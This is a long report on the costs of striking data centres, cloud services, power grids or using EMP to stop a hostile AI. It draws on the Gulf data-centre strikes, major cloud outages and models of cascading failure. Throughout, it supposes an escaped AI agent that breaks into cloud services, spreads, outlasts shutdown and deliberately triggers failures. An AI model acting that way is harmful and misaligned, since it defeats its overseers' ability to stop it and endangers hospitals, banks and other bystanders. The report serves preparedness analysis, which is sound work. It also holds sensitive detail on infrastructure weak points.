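Iran struck again in July. ICT Business cites a conflict monitor that recorded two attacks on a data centre in Askar, on July 18 and 21, and one on a site in Zallaq on July 24. Satellite images showed damage at both sites. AWS's region had been offline for months by then, so the July attacks probably interrupted little of its service. But Bahrain's main telephone company, Batelco, runs the Askar site and may have had other customers there, though there seems to be no public count of them.

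### Did the strikes stop any military workload?

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

The US military does use AWS. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it runs some workloads there, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. But AWS has regions all over the world, and no public evidence places those workloads in the three damaged buildings. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and the US military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. Banks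 and delivery apps are publicly known to have had outages, but no military program is publicly known to have stopped.

The Revolutionary Guard's other statements don't help much. It claimed that an attack had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain and gave assassinations as the reason (Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). Capacity reports that in July the Guard again claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there, this time in response to an attack on Iranian facilities.

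A government that bombed a data centre to stop an AI would also struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. Smoke and satellite images can show that a building is damaged, but the AI may have moved elsewhere an hour earlier. The strike would destroy the logs that investigators might have used to trace it.

### Proposals to attack AI facilities

Some writers have proposed attacking data centres to prevent dangerous AI from being built. Yudkowsky (2023), in an article for *Time*, argued for an international ban on large training runs and said countries should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that violates it. The strike would be a response to the owners breaking the ban, so the AI inside might not yet be hostile.

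*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence between states that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tries to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that country kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs. They could then move to cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally to physical attacks on data centres, though the paper considers these probably unnecessary. It argues that sabotage is easy enough for this deterrence to exist already.

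The paper also recommends building large AI data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger people living nearby. Remoteness would reduce deaths from blast and fire, but it would not protect distant customers, such as a bank whose software runs at the site. The advice suits training runs much better than ordinary cloud services, which providers like to keep near their users for fast responses.

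Covert sabotage could do far less collateral damage. Corrupting one training run may affect nobody else in the building, but damaging the cooling affects every customer. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers can take it "fully offline". Repairing chillers is still easier than replacing a burnt server hall.

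Wildeford (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, objects that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work. A country can see a missile attack and be nearly certain that it can retaliate. It would have a much harder time telling when a rival's AI project had crossed the threshold for sabotage, and it couldn't be sure that sabotage would do more than delay the project. If the two sides understand that threshold differently, one may attack over something the other considers routine.

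The Gulf strikes support both sides of this argument. They confirm that a few drones can put an expensive data centre out of action for months, but they also show how quickly software can move. A training run like the one Heim and colleagues considered, with 60,000 chips running for 90 days, is hard to move because it needs another 60,000 chips, whereas a finished agent that needs three virtual machines can run almost anywhere. MAIM is therefore more plausible as a way to stop a country from building an AI than as a way to stop one that has escaped.

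Data centres may also become harder targets. EnterpriseAM relays a Reuters report that the UAE is considering spreading its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus around the country instead of building it on one 26-square-kilometre site. Analysts also suggest jammers, nets, air defences and underground halls. These measures would protect a hostile AI just as well as they would protect the hospital's data from Iran.

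### Mixed-use data centres in the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows attacks only on military objectives. A civilian building becomes one if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs targeting software can therefore be a lawful target even if most of its customers are shops and hospitals. The attacker must still take feasible precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm counts. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, includes indirect harm that the attacker should expect, so deaths at a hospital that lost its records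 could count. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* excludes harm that it considers too remote. Most of the Tallinn experts also thought that data was not legally an "object", so the wrecked disks in Bahrain would count but the files on them might not. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, though many of its rules also bind them as customary law. These rules apply to armed conflicts, so they may not cover a government that bombs a data centre on its own territory to stop an AI that no enemy controls.

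### Electromagnetic pulse

If a hostile AI were running in thousands of buildings, a government couldn't bomb them all. In an analysis for RAND, Vermeer considers whether nuclear explosions in space could disable their electronics instead.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere releases gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, making them give off a burst of radio energy called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The pulse reaches the ground within a few thousandths of a second. Its first part lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage circuits by creating sudden voltages in cables and chips. A slower part drives currents through long power lines, which could black out the grid.

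Engineers commonly design protection against an electromagnetic pulse for a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. Metal around the equipment weakens the field, and every 20 decibels of shielding reduces it tenfold. The US military requires 80 decibels for some critical sites, which lowers the peak to 5 volts per metre. The pulse can also get in along power cables and metal data cables, so a metal wall isn't enough if a long cable passes through it unprotected.

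An electromagnetic pulse is a very poor way to stop an AI without harming bystanders. A data centre has metal cabinets, surge protection and often a metal-clad building, while a clinic's computers may sit on a desk by the window. The pulse could easily disable the clinic's computers and leave the AI running. Data centres also have their own generators, so they could keep running through a power cut that left most homes without electricity.

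Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. The country has an area of about 8 million square kilometres, so each detonation would have to cover 80,000 to 160,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 160 to 225 kilometres. A single explosion 400 kilometres above the centre of the country has a line of sight to the ground for some 2,200 kilometres in every direction, enough to reach the whole country. But a field strong enough to destroy shielded equipment covers a much smaller area than one that only trips a few switches.

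Even 100 detonations would cover only one country. Covering all the world's land except Antarctica at the same density would take roughly 800 to 1,700, by a crude extrapolation from Vermeer's figure. If the AI had copies abroad, a much smaller number would leave some of them running.

There is little direct evidence of what the pulse would do to modern servers, because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since 1962. That July, the American test Starfish Prime, at an altitude of 400 kilometres, damaged satellites and put out some 300 street lights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away. Today's chips work at much lower voltages than the electronics of 1962 and may be easier to destroy, but a data centre is better protected than a street light.

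Vermeer also warns of nuclear retaliation. Russia or China might detect dozens of missile launches and have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack. An American assurance that the missiles were meant for an AI would be hard to check, particularly as a nuclear attack might well begin with the same kind of explosion, to disable the other side's communications. If the pulse reached their territory or damaged their early-warning satellites, they would have even more reason to think they were under attack.

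## How one failure spreads through cloud software

Dependencies like those that spread the UAE outage to an undamaged zone can also bring down cloud software without any physical damage. Suppose the freight company's agent has broken into the service that checks passwords for a cloud region, and the engineer takes that service offline. Every server in the region keeps running, but the hospital's staff can't log in to the booking system, which may also lose access to its database.

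Nobody seems to have shut down a shared public cloud service to stop an AI, so the evidence comes by analogy from accidental outages. The companies responsible have described several of these outages in detail.

### Services that everything else uses

Programs in a cloud constantly need to look up one another's addresses, prove their identity and fetch their settings. Providers run shared services for these jobs, and most other services rely on them. A hospital knows that its booking system needs a database, but probably not that the database checks each login with an identity service, which may be in another region. If the identity service stops, the hospital's data is intact but staff can't reach it, and they may take a while to work out why.

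A service can also depend on a component that looks optional. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the service answer 3,000 a second. Wiping the cache destroys no data, because every answer is still in the database. But at full load, the database would then receive ten times as many requests as it can handle. An engineer who wiped the cache because she thought the AI was hiding there could take down the whole service.

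### How retries multiply

A program that gets no answer usually tries again. This works well if a message got lost, but it makes an overload worse.

Suppose a patient's phone app contacts a web server, which contacts a booking program, which contacts a records service, which reads a database. Each of the four callers tries up to three times. If the database is down, the app sends three requests to the web server, which sends three for each of those, or nine, to the booking program. The booking program then sends 27 to the records service, which sends 81 to the database, all because the patient pressed a button once. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable services, warns against retrying at several layers because the attempts multiply in this way.

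A database that still answers some requests gets fewer repeats. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the callers stop as soon as one succeeds, each patient's request produces an average of

(1 − p^81) / (1 − p)

attempts. That is two if half of all attempts fail, ten if 90% fail and about 56 if 99% fail. The more the database struggles, the more requests it receives, and so the more it struggles.

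Even a tiny overload can grow on its own. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the next 10,100, so it then rejects 200, and so on. If the server crashes, its requests go to other servers and may overload them too.

According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's client software now guards against this problem by default. It waits longer after each failure, adds a random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same time, and limits the total number of retries. Well-written software therefore shouldn't reach the upper bound of 81, although these limits don't apply to a worried patient who keeps pressing the button.

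### Failures that outlast their cause

In a metastable failure, a system stays down after the original trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues observed in a 2021 paper, quoted by Brooker (2021), that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can answer ten requests a second, normally receives five, and has room for 150 waiting requests. Its clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server didn't recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation, even though it was receiving only half as many new requests as it could answer.

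A queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, but clients give up after five, so the server spends its time answering requests that nobody is waiting for. Each new request can then lead to six attempts, so five new requests a second become 30, which keeps the queue full. When the researchers limited the queue to 35 requests, the server recovered. The longest wait was then about 3.5 seconds, so answers arrived before clients gave up.

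Getting out of this state usually means turning customers away. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 almost certainly won't help, because most servers are down and any that restart fail immediately. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000, so the operator must refuse about nine customers in ten for a while to restore service to everyone.

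Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by reading hundreds of public incident reports. These included at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Outages whose length was reported most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so these figures don't show how often a brief interruption turns into a long one.

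Metastable failures don't always involve overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to parts of a system whose self-stabilising mechanisms disrupt one another. At a large gaming platform, this made the number of active servers swing up and down.

These failures weaken the case for treating a reversible strike as mild. If the engineer takes a busy service offline for five minutes and then discovers her mistake, she can switch it back on at once, but the requests that built up might keep it down for hours. The control plane is particularly exposed. Isaacs and colleagues say that control-plane services are often central to major metastable outages, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) lists health checks and configuration updates among the operations at risk.

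### The AWS outage of October 20, 2025

All of these mechanisms appeared in an AWS outage that began in northern Virginia late on October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS. One AWS program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses the name should lead to, and three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, apply these plans.

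AWS had set up three copies to make the system more reliable, but that night one of them was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's name stopped leading to any address. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

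By then the failure had spread to the system that starts virtual machines. Manager programs check every physical server every few minutes and hold a lease on it, a temporary record that lets them control it. AWS can't start a virtual machine on a server without a lease. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since the fault began. Once the DNS fault was fixed and DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region. They made no progress because there were so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

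AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting selected managers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual machines could start again, but many had no network connection because the program that sets up connections had its own backlog. As a result, health checks by the load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, alternately failed and succeeded even for working machines, so the load balancers kept removing those machines and putting them back. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole zones and removed more capacity. Engineers ended this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic switch.

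| Service | Trouble began | Recovered | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m., October 19 | 2:40 a.m., October 20 | Its name led to no address |
| Starting virtual machines | 11:48 p.m., October 19 | 1:50 p.m., October 20 | Lost leases, then a backlog of network settings |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m., October 20 | 2:09 p.m., October 20 | Health checks on machines that weren't yet connected |
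| Some Redshift databases | 11:47 p.m., October 19 | 4:05 a.m., October 21 | Automation tried to replace their virtual machines and couldn't |

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the wider outage continued for nearly 12 more hours. People calling companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

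The outage also affected customers who had nothing running in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, couldn't run queries with one common type of login. A defect made Redshift look up each user's groups through an identity service in Virginia. Some customers in other regions also couldn't sign in to AWS's management console. An estimate of the harm based on a list of the Virginia region's customers would have missed those who used only other regions.

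Customers couldn't open support cases either. AWS's support system moved to another region as designed, but it relied on a program that supplied account details. It could bypass that program if a request failed, but the program returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the support system locked out legitimate users.

### Defensive changes that caused outages

The AWS fault arose in routine automation. Some other large outages began with changes that companies made to defend their customers, so they more closely resemble a strike against a hostile AI.

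CrowdStrike, the security company that later launched a kill switch for AI agents, makes software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out new rules to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and the Windows computers that received them crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new rules looked for a 21st piece of data where the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules and tests had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software had never tried to read it.

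CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the crashes grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking.

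The faulty update reached so many machines partly because CrowdStrike sent it out quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released its main software in stages and let customers delay installing it, but sent out rules quickly to keep up with attackers. The faulty update was one of these rules, so customers could not delay it.

Cloudflare had two outages within three weeks in late 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces the one on November 18 to a change in database permissions, part of an effort to improve security and reliability. The change caused duplicate entries in a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and software across Cloudflare's network crashed when loading it.

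At first, Cloudflare's engineers thought they were under attack. The system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also happened to go down. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the fault didn't cause a crash, but it scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people.

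Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings during the outage because the login page relied on Cloudflare's bot check, which was also down. After engineers replaced the file, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed the page for another 50 minutes.

The December 5 outage involved a kill switch. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company was rolling out protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, but an internal testing tool didn't work with the change. The tool wasn't needed at the time, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch meant for malfunctioning rules. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. This triggered an error that had gone unnoticed in the code for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned error messages.

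Cloudflare was introducing the protection gradually, but the kill switch used a different system that reached every server within seconds. Engineers call this tight coupling, meaning that parts are linked so directly that a failure passes between them before anyone can intervene. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports having kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail.

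| Outage | Time until the company reversed the change | Time from then until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About three hours | Most traffic at once; everything after about two and a half hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | About 25 minutes | Almost immediate |

The recovery times differ mainly because Cloudflare could send its servers a correction over the network. A crashed Windows computer generally needed someone to start it in a special mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire. At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 1.4 million hours of work.

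No major cloud outage of 2026 seems to have spread by a new mechanism. As of July, AWS had added no newer review to its list of major outages. On February 20, a Cloudflare outage withdrew some customers' internet routes. Google's suspension of Railway in May spread through another dependence that Railway's customers probably didn't know about.

### What a hasty strike could set off

Pausing the freight company's three virtual machines is unlikely to cause anything like this, because the command is routine and reaches only those machines. The risk is much greater if the agent has spread and the engineer sends every server in the cloud a new rule to kill any program that resembles it. CrowdStrike sent out its rules in a very similar way. Even if the rule detected the agent perfectly, it could still crash the servers, including ones the AI never reached.

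Engineers who shut down the control plane to stop a hostile AI might leave it running and lose their own means of stopping it. In the AWS outage, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and a hostile AI's would have too. But once a server's lease had run out, AWS couldn't change or shut down the virtual machines on that server until it renewed the lease. Engineers would do better to stop the AI's virtual machines before disabling the control plane.

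Cloudflare's engineers mistook the effects of their own faulty file for an attack, even though nobody was attacking them. Responders who expect an AI to fight back could easily mistake damage from their own strike for a counterattack and shut down even more.

The comparison with accidents is too pessimistic in some ways. AWS spent almost two hours looking for a way to recover its leases, whereas people planning a strike could prepare and rehearse the recovery. They could limit traffic beforehand, bring services back a few at a time and, if the AI allowed them the time, send a new rule to a small group of servers first. Companies also rarely publish reviews of emergency changes that work, so these cases show how such changes fail but not how often they do.

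In another respect the accidents were easier to deal with, because nobody was trying to prolong them. A hostile AI could start a metastable failure deliberately. In the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, ten minutes of extra traffic took the server down, and requests from ordinary customers kept it down after the extra traffic ended. By the time the engineer found the source of the extra traffic, blocking it would no longer restore the service, and she would have to turn away innocent customers as well.

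## How failures pass between power, communications and computing

The data centres affected by the AWS and Cloudflare outages still had electricity and working cables, but a larger strike could disrupt those too. Suppose the freight company's agent has spread through several data centres around one city, and the government orders all of those centres to shut down. One of them runs part of the local telephone network, which the electricity company uses to direct its repair crews. If a storm then brings down a power line, the crews take longer to repair it. Telephone masts that depend on that line may stop working in the meantime, which slows the crews further.

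No strike on an AI is known to have caused failures that spread between power, communications and computing. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and, by analogy, the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds.

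| Kind | What creates the link | Example at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One system uses what the other produces | The servers need electricity from a substation, and the backup generators need diesel |
| Cyber | One system needs information that the other carries | Staff in another city start and stop the servers over a telecoms company's cable |
| Geographic | One local event can damage both | The power cable and the data cable share a trench, so one explosion cuts both |
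| Logical | A law, a price or a human decision connects them | A law keeps hospital records in the country, so hospitals can use only the data centres there |

*Identifying and Analyzing Dependencies in and among Complex Cyber Physical Systems* uses the word interdependency only when two systems depend on each other. A data centre that needs cooling water depends on the water company. If the water company's control software also runs in that data centre, the two are interdependent.

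Backup generators protect a data centre only from its physical dependence on the grid. They don't help if staff can't reach the servers, or if an explosion cuts both the power cable and the data cable. Logical links are probably the easiest to miss, because they don't appear on maps of cables and pipes.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that engineers can't prevent every disaster by trying to find and protect all these links. Small faults happen all the time in any large system. In a complex one, some of them eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and operators can't immediately understand. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before operators work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

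He thought better management couldn't fully solve this. A complex system needs people close to the fault who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs quick, planned action directed from the centre, and he doubted that one organisation could do both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they can cause failures of their own, as Cloudflare's kill switch did.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers. Orders normally pass down a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, and several people watch each step. These organisations seem to switch between central and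 local control as needed, which Perrow thought was very difficult.

The disagreement is hard to settle because a long safe record can't rule out a very rare accident. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since its defenders can say that any system with a safe record just hasn't had its accident yet. Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, found enough false warnings and near misses in the history of American nuclear weapons to side mostly with Perrow.

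Perrow's view seems to fit a strike on shared infrastructure better. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes thousands of times, but people might have no practice at shutting down a city's data centres before they have to do it in an emergency. Drills would help, as would letting any engineer halt the shutdown. Batteries and stored fuel would also help by giving people hours to react, which loosens the coupling between systems.

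### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this kind of cascade mathematically, using two networks with the same number of nodes. One network can represent power stations and the other the computers that control them. Links within each network are random. Each station depends on one particular computer for control and supplies that computer with electricity.

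A node keeps working only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. If a strike removes some power stations at random, the computers they supplied also fail. Some of the remaining stations are cut off from the main power network, so they fail too, along with their computers. Because the two networks are wired differently, these losses isolate other computers, whose stations then fail. This continues until the failures stop or nothing is left.

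Let p be the share of nodes that survive the strike itself, k the average number of links per node, and S the share of all nodes still working at the end. For a single network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the part that still works. With two networks, a node and its partner each need such a link, so the chance is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

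A single network whose nodes average four links each keeps a large connected part as long as more than 25% (1/4) of its nodes survive the initial failure. This part shrinks gradually to nothing as the surviving share falls towards 25%. Two networks that depend fully on each other, with the same average, need at least about 61% (2.4554/4) of nodes to survive. At that threshold, about 31% (1.2564/4) still work after the failures have spread. Just below it, none do, because the equation for the working share has no solution except zero.

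The table shows the share of nodes still working in the struck network, with four links per node. The third column comes from extending the equations to networks where only half the nodes have a partner.

| Nodes that survive the strike | Still working: single network | Still working: half have a partner | Still working: all have a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 86% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 63% | 56% |
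| 62% | 55% | 53% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 51% | None |
| 30% | 9% | 5% | None |

If real infrastructure behaved like this model, a small strike would cause little further damage. Removing 10% of the nodes would disable another 6%. But a government that had removed 38% of the nodes and still had 37% working could disable the rest by removing another 2%, and the effects of smaller strikes would have given it little warning.

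The collapse could also look as if it were stopping. If 60% of the nodes survive the strike, the working share falls to 53% in the first round, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. The losses shrink to about 1.5 percentage points a round, then grow again until the last nodes fail in the fifteenth round. An engineer who saw the middle rounds might well conclude that the worst was over. (The model doesn't specify how long a round takes, and nobody repairs anything.)

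The threshold depends heavily on the number of links. With three per node instead of four, removing about 18% of the nodes is enough to cause a collapse. Hubs, which are nodes with many links, help a single network survive random losses. In paired networks, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that paired networks with a more uneven spread of links were more vulnerable to random failures.

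### How real systems differ from the model

The model can't be taken literally. A version of Poland's grid that researchers often use for simulations has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of 2.42 links per node. That is below the model's threshold of 2.4554, so two random networks with this few links would have no large working part even before a strike. But real grids aren't wired at random, and few of their parts depend completely on one partner.

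If only half the nodes have a partner, the threshold falls from 61% to about 28%, and the abrupt collapse becomes a gradual decline. Backup batteries have a similar effect, because a computer can keep working for some time after its power station fails.

When a power line fails, its power moves to every parallel path at once, so the next line to overload may be far away. Successive failures in a 1996 blackout in the western United States were often hundreds of miles apart, according to *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017). A more realistic model can therefore show greater vulnerability. In an earlier version of the paper (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in a model that calculated power flows than in one where failures simply spread from each node to its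 neighbours.

The 2017 paper paired a simulated power grid with a communications network and varied how many nodes were connected between the two. In one version, a power node failed whenever its communications partner did, and more connections made the grid more fragile. Real grids don't usually work this way, because a substation that loses its communications still carries electricity, although operators can no longer monitor or control it remotely. In two more realistic versions, more connections made the grid more robust because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. This was true even when communications nodes sometimes lost their own power.

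*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a moderate number of connections between networks best suppressed the largest cascades but made small ones more common.

Korkali and colleagues' result depends on the control network working and being under the control of its legitimate operators. A hostile AI that had broken into the network could use the same connections to overload lines, and a strike that disabled the network would remove the protection just when the grid needed it. The operators in their simulation also always chose the best available response, which real operators in a crisis might not do.

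Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, applied a cascade model to a map of Europe's high-voltage substations and the 552 buildings that house internet exchange points there. They removed the 5% of substations on the main grid that lay on the largest number of shortest paths between other substations. The direct loss of power to the buildings was only 0.1%, but the removal split the grid into 646 islands, each of which had to balance its own supply and demand. If only the largest island stayed on, 51.7% of the buildings lost grid power. If islands with enough generating capacity also stayed on, even by cutting off some customers, the loss could be as low as 8.8%.

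Someone planning a strike therefore can't judge the damage by looking at which buildings a substation supplies. The wide range also reflects uncertainty about whether the parts of a split grid will keep power. The European grid split into three islands in November 2006 and all three kept power, but Italy's grid collapsed after separating from the rest of Europe's in 2003. Shreedhar and colleagues' model doesn't calculate power flows, so it can't predict which of these would happen.

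### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the blackout to rising voltage. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, generators producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected in southern and western Spain. Some had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work but affects voltage. Without them, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. In Virginia in 2026, high voltage caused electricity customers, in this case data centres, to disconnect from the grid.

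Automatic systems cut off some customers to rebalance supply and demand, but this couldn't stop a cascade caused by high voltage. By 12:33:21, the peninsula's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that the abnormal voltage stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while frequency changes spread across the continental grid. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from brief disruption in a small part of France.

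Data centres in both countries switched to backup power and kept running. Traffic at four major internet exchange points still fell by 33% to 70%, according to an earlier study cited by Shreedhar and colleagues. They suggest that traffic may have fallen because the people and companies using the exchange points had lost power. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola, which received some of their internet traffic through Iberia.

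A hostile AI could keep running on its data centre's generators through a regional power cut. The power cut might disconnect it from some of its targets, but people trying to warn those targets would lose contact with them too.

Backup power wasn't always enough to keep services at full capacity. ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic control, had a backup system for power failures but relied on outside telecoms companies to carry voice and radar data. It says its centres in Madrid, Barcelona and Seville returned to full capacity the next day because those companies gradually restored service. Buying more diesel for the control centres wouldn't have removed this dependence.

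Backup fuel was nearly a problem too. The main industry standard requires data centres to store enough for 12 hours, which would have lasted until 12:33 a.m. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored 11 minutes before then, and Spain's about three and a half hours after. Several operators still kept their data centres running throughout, perhaps because they had more fuel or their local supply returned earlier.

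The internet can also reroute traffic into an area that is about to fail. To measure this, Shreedhar and colleagues withdrew internet routes from one test site at a time and tracked about 405,000 addresses. In a typical test, two thirds of the failed site's addresses moved to the four nearest sites. For sites on the continental European grid, most of those addresses stayed on the same grid. When they simulated a cascade that took down Amsterdam, Paris, Warsaw and Madrid together, 7% to 40% of each site's addresses would have moved to one of the other three.

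### Restarting each without the other

Most power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants with their own small generators. This is called a black start. Each of these stations powers a nearby line, then another power station and some customers, forming a small separate grid called an island. Once an island is stable, operators match its frequency to that of a neighbouring island and connect the two.

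Spain had eight of these islands running by 3:30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest. Some early attempts had failed, and certain lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand.

Operators need communications to coordinate each of these steps with power stations and field crews, but the batteries in telecoms equipment may run out before the grid returns. As a hypothetical example, suppose a restart takes 12 hours with working phones, but the batteries last only four hours. If crews work half as fast without phones, the remaining eight hours of work take 16, and the blackout lasts 20 hours. Communications failures reportedly slowed the recovery from Italy's 2003 blackout. Korkali and colleagues point out that these failures prolonged the blackout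 without spreading it, whereas in simple models of paired networks a communications failure spreads the blackout to new places.

Grid operators avoid a complete deadlock between power and communications by using private control networks that don't depend on the public internet and have batteries at most nodes. But crews may still use ordinary mobile phones, and an electricity company that moved its control software to a public cloud would need that cloud running before it could restore the cloud's power. ENTSO-E lists both communication and black-start testing among the areas where restoration needs to improve.

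Data centres complicate the restart because they are large customers. Connecting a 25-megawatt site has little effect on a grid as large as Virginia's, but a newly restarted section of the grid, called an island, might have only 500 megawatts of generators, with enough energy stored in their rotating parts to supply that output for four seconds. Connecting the site would make the island's frequency start falling at about 0.3 hertz per second, according to the swing equation. Operators might therefore leave large data centres on their backup generators until the grid is stronger, even if the fuel is running low.

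After a strike on a hostile AI, engineers would need communications to restart the grid, but reconnecting the public network could let surviving copies of the AI contact one another again. Engineers could avoid this by coordinating the restart over radio or private lines that the AI had never reached, and reconnecting the public internet only after removing the AI from the machines on it. Hospitals and shops would then get electricity back before the internet.

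## Countermeasures that spread by themselves

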